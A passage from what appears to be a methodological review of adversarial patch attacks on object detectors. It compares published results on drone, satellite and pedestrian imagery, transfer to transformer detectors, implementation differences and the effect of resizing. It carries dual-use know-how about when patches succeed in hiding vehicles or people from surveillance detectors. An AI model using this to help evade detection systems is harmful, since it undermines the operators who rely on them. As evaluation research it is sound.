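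When vehicles are counted, the optimised pattern had a similar effect on both models: each missed the vehicle in roughly 400 more views than with the unoptimised decal. The corresponding rates are 60% for DeepLabv3 and 18% for FCN, mainly because DeepLabv3 had so few vehicles to lose. The similar counts don't make the models equally robust, since FCN had three times as many vehicles to lose. But the rates alone exaggerate how much more damage the pattern did to DeepLabv3.

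The same tests include some narrow successes against detectors. In the examples that Shrestha, Mahima and Perera show for the detector RetinaNet, the vehicle's best remaining score was between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. One vehicle had a clean score of only 0.57, so a fall of 0.11 was enough to hide it. Another started at 0.90 and fell by 0.48, but each counts equally as one success.

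Differences within a single detector point the same way, though less clearly. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, trained YOLOv5 detectors on VisDrone, a collection of drone images, and put patches on four classes of object. These are the AP values for the small version of the detector, starting from COCO training:

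| Class | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Bus | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Truck | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Cars lost 20% of their clean AP to a patch of random noise, and trucks lost 70%. Cars made up nearly 60% of the labelled objects, so the detector had far more examples of them to train on. But the larger version of the detector had a clean AP of 0.56 on trucks and still lost 73% of it to a random patch. People had the second-highest clean AP and lost the largest share of it to the optimised patch. Clean accuracy is only one of several things that determine how vulnerable a class is to patches, and object size is probably another.

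### Four detectors and two patches

The study by Hartnett and colleagues shows what happens when target quality ranges from useless to good. Most of the team worked at RAND, a US research organisation, and they wanted to know whether patches still work against cameras that look down from drones, aircraft or satellites. They started from one Faster R-CNN detector pre-trained on COCO, which consists mostly of photographs taken from the ground. They left one copy as it was and fine-tuned three others, meaning that they continued the training on new images:

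- xView: satellite images with 60 classes of object, in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground.
- COWC: images taken from aircraft, at 15 cm per pixel, with four classes of vehicle.
- OATML: drone images of a single military vehicle, a HMMWV, in the California desert. RAND had collected them for an earlier project.

Hartnett and colleagues fine-tuned each detector for only 20 passes through its training images, with the same settings, which took between one and eight hours on a graphics processor. They then kept the version with the highest mAP on the test images, so the clean scores are, if anything, slightly too high. They tested each fine-tuned detector on images from its own dataset and the COCO-only detector on COWC.

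For each detector they optimised two square patches, 160 and 320 pixels wide, with full access to the network. They also scored a random patch of each size. The table gives mAP followed by mean recall, both on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | No patch | Random, 160 | Optimised, 160 | Random, 320 | Optimised, 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO only | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
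| xView | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| COWC | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| OATML | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The COCO-only row says nothing about the attack, because the detector found practically nothing to begin with.

The xView detector's clean mAP of 0.05 is harder to judge, because xView is a difficult dataset. For comparison, Hartnett and colleagues report that the baseline detector released by the organisers of the xView competition scored about 0.22 and the winner scored 0.28. A clean mAP of 0.25 would therefore have been good on xView, although it would be bad for a detector of cars in clear photographs. The target reached less than a quarter of the baseline's score. This comparison is rough because Hartnett and colleagues don't say whether the competition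 used the same IoU thresholds, and a score at 0.5 alone would be higher for the same detector. A difference in thresholds could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The drops for the optimised patches show how little such a target can tell us:

| Optimised patch | xView | COWC | OATML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 pixels | 5 points (100%) | 26 points (58%) | 57 points (80%) |
| 320 pixels | 3 points (60%) | 45 points (100%) | 69 points (97%) |

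With the small patch, the xView detector has the largest relative drop and the smallest absolute drop. With the large patch, it has the smallest drop by both measures. The larger patch also seems to damage it less than the smaller one, contrary to the general pattern Hartnett and colleagues describe. This may have a real cause, since the small xView patch was the only one they optimised with random resizing. But the difference is only two points of mAP, which is small enough for rounding to matter. A printed fall from 0.05 to 0.02 could be a relative drop of 44% to 73%. For the OATML detector with the small patch, rounding leaves a range of only 79% to 81%.

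The OATML detector had the highest clean score. The small patch cut its mAP from 0.71 to 0.14, but its recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector still drew a well-placed box around the vehicle almost as often as before, but many false boxes now ranked above the correct one.

AP and recall give a rough estimate of the number of false boxes. If precision were the same at every level of recall, AP would be about recall times precision. An AP of 0.14 with a recall of 0.74 would then mean a precision of about 0.19, or about four false boxes for each correct one. For the large patch, an AP of 0.02 with a recall of 0.73 would mean a precision of about 0.03, or several dozen false boxes for each correct one.

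*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem in attacks on pedestrian detectors, where mAP often falls because the detector still detects the person but draws overlapping or badly fitting boxes. Extra boxes are the likelier cause of the OATML result. Badly fitting boxes can't explain much of it, because they would have lowered recall at the stricter IoU thresholds.

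This doesn't quite prove that a working system would still have reported the vehicle. The recall figure counts up to 100 boxes per image, including low-confidence ones, and the patch could have pushed the correct box below the threshold an operator would use. The COWC results are clearer, because the large optimised patch reduced recall from 0.62 to 0.01, which means the detector missed almost every vehicle.

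### The failed physical test

Hartnett and colleagues then tested their patches on a property in the California desert. They fixed printed patches to the roof of a Jeep, laid others on the ground along its route, and filmed the moving Jeep by drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The largest prints were four feet square. The researchers ran all four detectors on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In the frames they show, no false boxes appeared on the patches, and the Jeep was still detected, usually as some kind of truck.

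The weakness of the target detectors may explain this. None of them had trained on this site, and Hartnett and colleagues report no clean score for the desert footage. In their example frames, the xView detector labels the Jeep a "haul truck", a "truck" and, at close range, a building, and it also detects background objects that aren't there. If the Jeep had vanished from the detections in some frames, it would have been hard to tell whether the patch was responsible.

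But the patches mainly worked by creating false boxes, which a detector can produce without finding any real objects. If a detector already reports objects that aren't there, patches should easily make it produce false boxes. Poor training is therefore not a very convincing explanation for why no false boxes appeared on the patches.

The size of the patches in the image is a more likely explanation. At xView's resolution, a 160-pixel patch covers 48 metres of ground, whereas the printed one was 1.2 metres wide, and digital resizing tests suggested that the patches were very sensitive to scale. Two other results fit this explanation: the patches produced false boxes when the team photographed them close up with a phone, and they worked when the team inserted them digitally into desert images.

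The quality of the target detectors still limits the conclusion, because each patch depends on the detector it was optimised on. A patch that exploits the quirks of a badly trained network may be less robust than one optimised on a good network. The test shows that these patches failed against these detectors from this height. Hartnett and colleagues go further and conclude that adversarial patches don't seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems, although they accept that better models or other attacks could change the result. Other outdoor tests have had different results. Du and colleagues' patches, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres, considerably lowered the objectness scores of real cars.

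A failed physical test is more informative if the evaluator first counts how often the detector succeeds without the patch. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera did this with printed decals on model cars. Their detector found the car in 23 of 24 clean photographs. Within the range of simulated heights they had 21 usable pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, and the attack succeeded in none of them. Zero successes in $n$ independent trials give an upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence, of

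$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no successes in 21 pairs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the physical success rate is 13.3%. The success rate in the simulator was 12.1%, so the physical test can't show that the attack works less well in print. With no successes in 100 pairs, the limit would have been about 3%.

Hartnett and colleagues filmed far more material, but they don't report how many frames the detectors found the Jeep in when no patch was present, so readers can't calculate a similar limit. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so they wouldn't count as separate trials.

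Shrestha, Mahima and Perera also tested a segmentation model on the photographs, but it found the car well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean images. They reported no success rate for it. The same model had found the car in 1,800 of the 2,534 simulator views, so whether a target is adequate can depend on the images used.

### Clean scores in recent aerial studies

Recent attack studies on drone and satellite images often report the detector's clean score, but an outside score to compare it with can be hard to find.

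Woo and Lee fine-tuned their detector on COWC but tested it on footage of a side street, so published COWC results don't show whether its clean mAP of 56.22 is good for that street. Hartnett and colleagues' COWC detector scored 0.45, but that score isn't comparable either, because it comes from different images and four classes of vehicle.

Studies that use a public dataset often change it. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on detectors for satellite and aerial images, uses 100 images with 407 aircraft from the public dataset DIOR. Scores on the full DIOR test set don't apply to this selection, which may well be harder or easier than the rest. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas used VisDrone, but kept only four classes and removed every object that covered less than 0.05% of the image, to leave enough room for a patch. The smallest objects are usually the hardest to detect, so their clean mAPs of 0.64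 to 0.71 are probably higher than the same detectors would score on the unmodified benchmark.

Such a study could also run its detector once on the standard test set, with the standard scoring and no attack. This would show how the detector compares with others, and the study could still choose its own images for the attack.

### Realistic targets and strong targets

Hartnett and colleagues used lightly tuned detectors partly because they knew of no public model suited to their site and no obvious labelled dataset for training one. They also argue that a detector perfectly tuned to one test site would be an unrealistic target, because many real users will take a pre-trained detector, fine-tune it lightly or not at all, and use it on images that differ noticeably from its training data.

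*ARMOR* supports part of this argument. Each camera site has its own viewing angle, height and light, and people have to label its images by hand. A site typically yields hundreds of labelled images, and the study's training sets had fewer than 1,000.

A detector trained on few labels can still be good, however. Even with those small training sets, the *ARMOR* detectors had an average confidence of over 0.90 on clean images. Confidence isn't accuracy, but a detector that misses most cars would be unlikely to reach that average. These detectors started from a model already trained to find cars, and the new images came from the camera they would be used with.

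The OATML detector supports the same conclusion. It received the same brief fine-tuning as the xView detector, and its score of 0.71 is close to the 69.1 out of 100 that Zhang and colleagues' strong baseline reaches over the same IoU thresholds. Its task was easy, since it had only one class and its test images came from the same drone project as its training images. But an operator who labels a few hundred images from their own camera would be in roughly the same position.

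Strong target detectors make it easier to tell what caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues' best patch made their ship detector miss 41% of the ships and raise about one false alarm per image. The detector had a clean mAP of 96.7 at an IoU of 0.5, so it can have missed few of those ships before the attack. An attack that has no effect on a strong detector is also informative, because the detector made many correct detections that the attack could have disrupted.

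Researchers comparing attacks or detector designs need a strong target, because it shows whether an attack can defeat a design that has been trained properly. A lightly tuned target shows what would happen to a particular kind of user, but only if it resembles the detector that user would run. Someone who already operates a detector should test that one, whatever its clean score.

Few users probably rely on detectors as weak as the weakest targets in Hartnett and colleagues' study. An operator who tried the COCO-only detector on overhead images would see within minutes that it found almost nothing. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch matters only if it works better than simpler methods, such as camouflage or throwing a sheet over a stop sign. But if the detector already misses most vehicles, an attacker can usually avoid detection without doing anything.

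## Which detector is attacked, and in which implementation

Researchers have tested most published attacks on the same few old detectors. Faster R-CNN (2015) works in two stages. One part of the network proposes regions that may contain an object, and another classifies them. YOLOv2 (2016) and YOLOv3 (2018) locate and classify objects in a single pass, which is faster. Winter and colleagues list twelve recent attacks, all tested on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN or both. Seven were also tested on a detector that uses transformers, the type of network behind many of today's most accurate detectors.

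### Why the old targets persist

Early physical attacks influenced which detectors later work targeted. According to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), the first printed patches for hiding people from a detector targeted only YOLOv2. Researchers who want to compare a new attack with published scores have a reason to choose the same detector.

Software is another reason. Winter and colleagues point out that the code for several leading attacks depends on early versions of MMDetection, an open-source library of detectors, and that those versions lack newer designs. Some attacks also need a component that only certain detectors have. Phantom Sponges, for example, can only be generated on a YOLO detector.

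Researchers also seem to reuse each other's trained copies of detectors. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called AFOG on twelve transformer detectors and three older ones. Their clean mAPs for the older three (YOLOv3, SSD300 and Faster R-CNN) are the same, to two decimal places, as those Chow and colleagues reported in 2020.

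Success against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN is weak evidence that an attack works on detectors in general. The attack may exploit a component that newer designs lack, in which case the results overstate the danger to those designs. But if the attack fails on a newer detector, the reason may just be that nobody optimised it for that detector.

Testing more versions of YOLO only partly solves this. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used eight targets, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 plus Faster R-CNN, but no transformer detector. They also treated each detector's output on the clean images as the ground truth, so every detector starts with an mAP of 100, even if it misses half the people in those images.

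### Seven detectors under the same attacks

Winter and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of transfer attacks on old and new detectors. They tested seven COCO-trained detectors on the VOC2007 test set at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attacks optimised their perturbations on one or two source models, and every detector was then tested on the same attacked images.

The detectors differ in their backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features for the rest of the detector. ResNet-50, DarkNet-53 and CSPNet are convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring pixels. Swin is a transformer that comes in several sizes, including Swin-T (tiny) and Swin-L (large). DETR has a convolutional backbone but uses a transformer to predict the boxes. DINO, a later relative of DETR, uses transformers here for both the backbone and the box prediction.

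The published results are relative drops in mAP, some of which the table converts to the remaining mAP. An asterisk marks a target that was also a source model. OSFD distorts the detector's internal features without targeting a particular kind of error, and CAA is designed to change labels.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | OSFD, source YOLOv3 | OSFD, source Faster R-CNN | OSFD, source Mask R-CNN | CAA, sources YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN |
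|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 6.6* | 22.4 | 24.8 | 6.0* |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 46.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 7.4 | 3.4* | 8.1 | 3.4* |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 36.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 12.6 | 19.5 | 0.5* | 73.2 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 13.7 | 26.1 | 20.9 | 78.2 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 65.1 | 75.8 | 53.6 | 86.2 |

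When YOLOv3 was the source model for OSFD, DETR lost 89.5% of its clean mAP, leaving about 8 points, while DINO lost 27.3%, leaving about 65. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer detectors, and that the most recent models, such as YOLOX and DINO, are more robust. They add that this is partly because neither YOLOX nor DINO was ever a source model.

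### Are newer detectors more robust?

The results for Mask R-CNN show how much access can matter. It lost 15.8% of its clean mAP under CAA, which didn't use it as a source, and 99.4% under OSFD when it was the source. These are different attacks, so access doesn't explain the whole gap. But under OSFD alone, Mask R-CNN kept 12.6 and 19.5 mAP points when the attack used other sources, compared with 0.5 when Mask R-CNN was the source. This comparison doesn't include an equivalent test on DINO.

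Access can't fully explain DINO's lead, though. FCOS, DETR and YOLOX were never sources either, and under OSFD with YOLOv3 as the source they kept 6 to 14 points.

In the same test, detectors with higher clean mAP had smaller relative drops, with one small exception at the bottom of the range. But clean accuracy seems unlikely to explain the gap between YOLOX and DINO. YOLOX's clean mAP was only 2.1 points lower, yet it lost 84.3% of it, three times as much as DINO.

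In some of the tests, attacks seem to transfer better between detectors with the same backbone. With Faster R-CNN as the source for OSFD, the three detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone lost between 93% and 97%, and the other four lost between 15% and 78%. FCOS lost slightly more than Faster R-CNN, the model the attacker had optimised on. Detectors with the same backbone often start from the same pretrained weights, so an attack on one detector's features may be close to a white-box attack on the other's. DINO's largest loss also came when the source was Mask R-CNN, the only source with a Swin backbone. But the ResNet-50 detectors lost about 90% even when YOLOv3 was the source, so an attack can transfer well without a shared backbone.

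A transformer in one part of the detector wasn't enough to protect it, since OSFD badly damaged both DETR, which uses one to predict boxes, and Mask R-CNN, which has one as its backbone. The lack of a duplicate-removal step doesn't explain much either. Phantom Sponges is designed to overload that step, which DETR lacks, yet DETR lost 18.4%, compared with 16.0% for YOLOv3, the source model, and 2.3% for DINO.

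The remaining explanation is some combination of DINO's large backbone, its design and its training, which these seven detectors can't separate. "Newer" is also ambiguous here, since the Mask R-CNN design dates from 2017 and its Swin backbone from 2021. Adding DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone and Mask R-CNN with Swin-L as targets would help a good deal. If DINO with ResNet-50 lost as much as DETR, and Mask R-CNN with Swin-L lost as little as the DINO already tested, the backbone would be the likely cause.

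Lian and colleagues tested far more detectors (48), but their comparison has a similar limitation because they put existing adversarial patterns on simulated vehicles and people instead of optimising new ones for each detector. Most of the vehicle patterns had little effect on the latest YOLO models, which they attribute to attacks lagging behind detector development. They also found that accurate detectors aren't necessarily robust.

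### White-box tests of transformer detectors

DINO is much more vulnerable when the attacker can optimise on it directly. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed et al., 2026) attacks the weights that determine which parts of an image a transformer combines. On COCO, the attack reduced the mAP of DINO with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 1.44, a relative drop of 97%. Random noise within the same budget reduced it only to 56.2.

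The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, about the same as the 7 that Winter and colleagues measured for OSFD. The clean scores aren't comparable, because the COCO figure includes stricter IoU thresholds. But a drop of 97%, compared with 15% to 40% for OSFD, is strong evidence that DINO's robustness in the transfer tests came largely from the attacker's lack of access to the model.

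Yahn and colleagues found a similar gap. They collected published results for five transfer attacks on a detector with a Swin-L backbone, which lowered its score from 56.8 points to between 42.3 and 50.7. Their own white-box attack lowered it to 7.3 with half the perturbation budget. The figures come from different papers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

A single white-box attack can still give a misleading ranking. Yahn and colleagues ran three versions of AFOG: a general one, one that hides objects and one that invents them. These are some of the COCO results:

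| Detector | Clean mAP | General | Hiding | Inventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

A study that used only the general version would have found DETA the most robust of the twelve transformer detectors, with 25.6 points left, but the hiding version reduced it to 3.7. Each detector's lowest score across the three versions is between 0.9 and 5.1. The highest of these belongs to a DETR variant, the oldest design in the group, but the ranking probably means very little when all the scores are so close to zero.

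Backbones can also be studied separately, as Jayasundara and colleagues did by running one version of their attack on DINO with six different backbones. Five lost between 90% and 93% of their clean mAP. The sixth, EVA, which has over a billion parameters, lost 81% and kept 11.56 points of mAP. Its size could have helped, but the hiding version of AFOG left only 4.1 points on the same design, so the first attack may have been too weak. The choice of backbone made little difference, at least when the attacker had full access to the model.

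Jayasundara and colleagues also report a result relevant to the test proposed above. They optimised perturbations on DETR and transferred them to DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone. DINO's mAP fell from 49.2 to 12.19, a drop of 75%, so its design doesn't protect against transfer attacks in general. The result doesn't settle whether Swin-L does, because DETR is more closely related to DINO than any of the source models that Winter and colleagues used, and the two detectors also had the same backbone here.

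These white-box scores may not hold for every way of running the detector, since Winter and colleagues found that AFOG lost most of its effect on DETR when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions.

### Transfer between old and new designs

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, tested transfer in the other direction, from four versions of DETR to Faster R-CNN. They measured it with a transfer rate, which divides the AP points lost by the target by the points lost by the source model:

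$$TR = \frac{AP^{\text{target}}_{\text{clean}} - AP^{\text{target}}_{\text{attacked}}}{AP^{\text{source}}_{\text{clean}} - AP^{\text{source}}_{\text{attacked}}}$$

On COCO, PGD perturbations from DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone had a transfer rate of 106% to DETR with ResNet-101. PGD is a standard attack that changes the image in many small steps. The rate to Faster R-CNN was only 55%, even though it also had a ResNet-50 backbone, so a shared backbone doesn't guarantee strong transfer.

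The transfer rate has the same weakness as the absolute drop, because a target with a higher clean score has more points to lose. On KITTI, a set of street scenes photographed from a car, one version of DETR fell from 35.2 to 17.6 AP under FGSM, and the transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 105.9%. Faster R-CNN therefore lost slightly more points than DETR, but its clean score was 55.3, so it lost about 34% of its AP, whereas DETR lost 50%. Nazeri and colleagues suggest that the higher transfer rates on KITTI may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the difference in clean scores could explain at least part of the pattern.

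### Comparisons with equal access

A test of whether newer detectors are more robust is fairer when the attacker has the same access to all of them. Three studies from 2026 come close to meeting this condition, but they reach different conclusions.

Yan and colleagues optimised a patch on each of their eight detectors and tested it on the same detector. On INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, mAP under attack was 11.98 for YOLOv3, 18.87 for YOLOv4, 7.42 for YOLOv8 and 6.95 for YOLOv9. It was highest for Faster R-CNN, the oldest design, at 28.40. These results do not suggest that newer versions resist better, although the paper sets every clean score to 100, which hides any differences in clean accuracy. The transfer results are harder to use because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which detector was the source and which the target.

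*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) gave the attacker no access to any of its detectors. It combined patches optimised on image classifiers with natural noise and tested them on COCO. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 36.88 to 20.89, YOLOv8's from 36.69 to 15.87 and YOLOv11's from 45.66 to 25.54. The relative drops are 43%, 57% and 44%, so the newer detectors were no more robust. The patch alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only about 3 points, so the combined test mostly measures resistance to noise.

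*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) does find a transformer detector more robust. Its attack uses only the detector's output scores and adjusts the patch through repeated queries. It hid objects in 89.7% of cases on Faster R-CNN, 77.5% on YOLOv5 and 59.1% on YOLOS, the transformer. With a limited number of queries, a detector that merely needs more queries to attack will look more robust. This might still matter in practice, since a real attacker's queries may also be limited.

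The evidence suggests that attacks optimised on old convolutional detectors often fail on large transformer detectors. This protects users of the transformer detectors only while attackers keep using the old source models. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that newer detectors are more robust.

### Two copies of YOLOv3

Even two detectors with the same name can give completely different results. The 2020 attack by Chow and colleagues, called TOG, comes with its own copy of YOLOv3. Winter and colleagues tested five variants of the attack on that copy and on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection:

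| TOG variant | mAP, YOLOv3 in TOG's code | mAP, YOLOv3 in MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Hiding | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Inventing | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |

The untargeted attack removed 98% of the first copy's clean mAP and 22% of the second's. YOLOv3 would look almost defenceless in a paper that reported only the first result, but might look fairly robust in one that reported only the second. The variants also rank differently on the two copies. Inventing objects was the weakest variant on TOG's copy but did more damage than either form of mislabelling on the MMDetection copy.

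The MMDetection copy isn't especially robust. OSFD, a newer attack, reduced its score to 22.4 when the source was Faster R-CNN, a completely different design. An older attack did far less damage from a detector with the same name. Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their main comparison because it transfers so poorly.

Several things can differ between two copies:

- **Weights.** Training starts from random values and shows the images in random order, so two runs produce different networks even with the same code and data. A perturbation optimised on one network may rely on details that the other doesn't share.
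- **Training data.** One copy may have learned the 80 classes of COCO and another the 20 classes of VOC.
- **Preprocessing.** One program may stretch an image to a square while another keeps its proportions and pads the edges. They may also scale the pixel values differently.
- **Input size.** A perturbation optimised for an image 416 pixels wide becomes a different pattern when software enlarges it to 608.

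The comparison by Winter and colleagues doesn't show which of these mattered most. Older tests by Wu and colleagues come closer to isolating the weights. They optimised patches on detectors with downloaded weights, then tried them on copies of the same designs that they had trained themselves. The scores are AP for people on COCO images:

| Detector | Downloaded weights: clean → patched | Retrained weights: clean → patched |
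|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 → 10.7 | 62.7 → 7.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 → 17.8 | 74.5 → 36.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-C4) | 78.7 → 24.5 | 78.7 → 24.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-FPN) | 82.2 → 23.5 | 82.1 → 19.6 |

Retraining gave no protection for three of the four designs. Only the retrained YOLOv3 resisted noticeably better, and its clean score was also 7 points lower, so its training probably differed in more than the random starting values. New weights therefore don't always stop an attack. But these patches had to work on thousands of photographs at random sizes and angles, so they should depend less on the details of one network than a perturbation that TOG optimises for a single image.

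Small changes to the weights can matter more for whole-image perturbations. Winter and colleagues trained the MMDetection copy of YOLOv3 further on unattacked VOC images. Its clean mAP stayed at 75.8, but its score under a mild version of EBAD rose from 22.0 to 48.7. They attribute this to a closer match between the training and test images. However, they probably made the attacked images with the original weights, so part of the gain may have come from testing the attack on different weights from those it was optimised on.

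### Designs that would separate the causes

An evaluator could find out why the two copies of YOLOv3 differ by changing one thing at a time. Loading the same weights into both programs would show how much of the difference comes from the software. Running both sets of weights in the same program, with the same preprocessing and input size, would show how much comes from training. Repeating this with several training runs would show whether the difference exceeds the usual variation between runs.

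A study that compares designs should use every detector as both a source and a target of attacks. The results then form a square table, with white-box scores on the diagonal and transfer scores everywhere else. A detector with high scores only off the diagonal resists attacks transferred from the other models but not attacks made on it directly. Transfer scores also depend on the source. Wu and colleagues found that a patch from one version of Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 with an AP of 57.6, while a patch from YOLOv2 left it with 18.1. A study that used only the Faster R-CNN patch would have made YOLOv3 look much safer than it was.

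The set of detectors should also include pairs that differ in one respect, such as two detectors with the same design and training images but different backbones. Clean accuracy is harder to hold constant because a better backbone usually raises it. Evaluators could attack copies of a detector saved at several points during training, which would show how vulnerability changes with clean accuracy within a single design.

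OSFD took 44 seconds per image on the graphics card that Winter and colleagues used, so attacking 500 images with each of seven source models would take about 43 hours, which is manageable. Adapting old attack code to run on newer detectors would probably take longer.

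## Resizing and tiling before detection

A 4K video frame is 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. Suppose a drone films a car that covers 48 by 20 pixels of the frame and has a patch 16 pixels square on its roof. If the detector takes images 640 pixels wide and the software shrinks the frame to that width, every length falls to a sixth, so the car becomes 8 pixels long and the patch less than 3 pixels wide. If the software instead cuts the frame into tiles 640 pixels square, the car and patch keep their original size in pixels.

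The loss is larger by area. The patch shrinks from 256 pixels, each of which the attacker can colour freely, to about 7. Each of those mixes roughly 36 original pixels, so fine stripes and speckles blend into a flat colour. The car shrinks by the same factor, from 960 pixels to about 27. Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, tested detectors on drone images without any attack and found that they missed almost everything smaller than about 6 pixels in the image the network received. The shrunken car is close to that limit even without a patch.

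Shrinking the image therefore weakens both the attack and the detector, so the measured vulnerability can rise or fall. The table shows invented results for 100 such cars.

| How the frame reaches the detector | Cars found, no patch | Cars found, with patch | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles at native resolution | 90 | 30 | 67% |
| Shrunk, remaining cars easy to see | 40 | 36 | 10% |
| Shrunk, remaining cars barely detectable | 40 | 8 | 80% |

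If the 40 cars still detected after shrinking stand out clearly, the blurred patch hardly affects them and the attack looks almost harmless. In that case, a user who switched from tiling to shrinking would detect six more cars under attack but 50 fewer without one. If the 40 cars are only just detectable, even a blurred patch on the roof is enough to make the detector miss most of them. The detector then looks more vulnerable than it did with tiling, even though hardly any of the optimised pattern is left.

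### Where in the pipeline the attack goes in

An evaluator can add an attack to the small image that the network receives, to the full-size image file, or to the scene in front of the camera. Each choice assumes an attacker with different access. Changing the network's input requires access to the software that runs the detector, and Hartnett and colleagues point out that someone with access to the defender's computers could probably do worse than alter pixels. They suggest a more realistic case, in which one service collects images, another processes them, and the attacker changes them in transit. That attacker would normally alter an image before the detector's software resizes it.

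In their digital tests, Woo and Lee pad each photograph to a square, paste the patch, add any simulated weather, shrink the image to 256 × 256 pixels and run the detector. The patch therefore shrinks along with the car, as it would in a real photograph. A patch pasted at full sharpness after the image was shrunk could have given the detector detail that a real camera image would have lost.

The order of resizing and perturbation can greatly affect an attack's measured strength. Winter and colleagues ran the AFOG attack on DETR, which had a clean mAP of 80.3, and allowed pixel values to change by up to 30 out of 255. AFOG resizes each image before computing the perturbation. DETR's mAP under attack was 13.23 at that size, a relative drop of 84%. When they resized the attacked images back to their original dimensions, it was 66.56, a drop of 17%.

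Winter and colleagues don't report a score for clean images that went through the same steps, so some of the remaining loss could come from the resizing itself. They left AFOG out of their main comparison because it was so brittle. The result shows that resizing mostly defeats this version of AFOG, which wasn't designed to survive it, but not that resizing protects DETR in general.

The perturbation budget also depends on the order. OSFD also resizes images during the attack. Winter and colleagues measured its largest pixel change at the attack's output size, but measured the visibility of the changes after resizing the images back. Resizing that averages neighbouring pixels tends to reduce the largest change, so a budget is incomplete without an image size.

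### How much rescaling an attack survives

Hartnett and colleagues tried much milder rescaling on the patches that had failed in their desert test. In a few example images from xView, they shrank either the patch or the image around it to 89.5% of its original size. Either change eliminated the patch's effect.

Lost detail may not be the whole explanation. When Hartnett and colleagues shrank only the surrounding image, the patch kept all its pixels, at least until the detector's software resized the result. The patch may have depended on its exact size relative to the network's filters or to nearby objects. The researchers tried six standard resizing methods and showed results for the one that harmed the attack least. They also report that varying a patch's size during optimisation didn't help. These examples are illustrations without a success rate over many images, so they don't show how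 often a 10% change defeats the patch.

*Area is all you need* (Niederhut, 2023) does give success rates. Niederhut optimised a small pattern to hide people from YOLOv2 and repeated it across a shirt in 8-centimetre squares. He then filmed one person wearing the shirt from 2 metres away, which gave about 200 frames. He counted the attack as successful in a frame if YOLOv2 reported no person with a confidence of at least 0.4.

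| Frame size | Success rate | Mean confidence for "person" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 89% | 0.05 |
| 960 × 540 | 79% | 0.11 |
| 480 × 270 | 7% | 0.49 |

Heavy JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 25%, had a much smaller effect and left a success rate of 74%.

In this test, YOLOv2 still found the wearer in 93% of the quarter-size frames, so shrinking hurt the attack far more than the detector. A person 2 metres from the camera covers enough pixels to remain detectable after shrinking, whereas the car in the 4K frame covers very few. Niederhut reports the mean confidence for the control shirt, a black-and-white checkerboard, only at full size, where it was 0.83. The pattern may therefore still have had some effect at quarter size, but it is hard to say how much.

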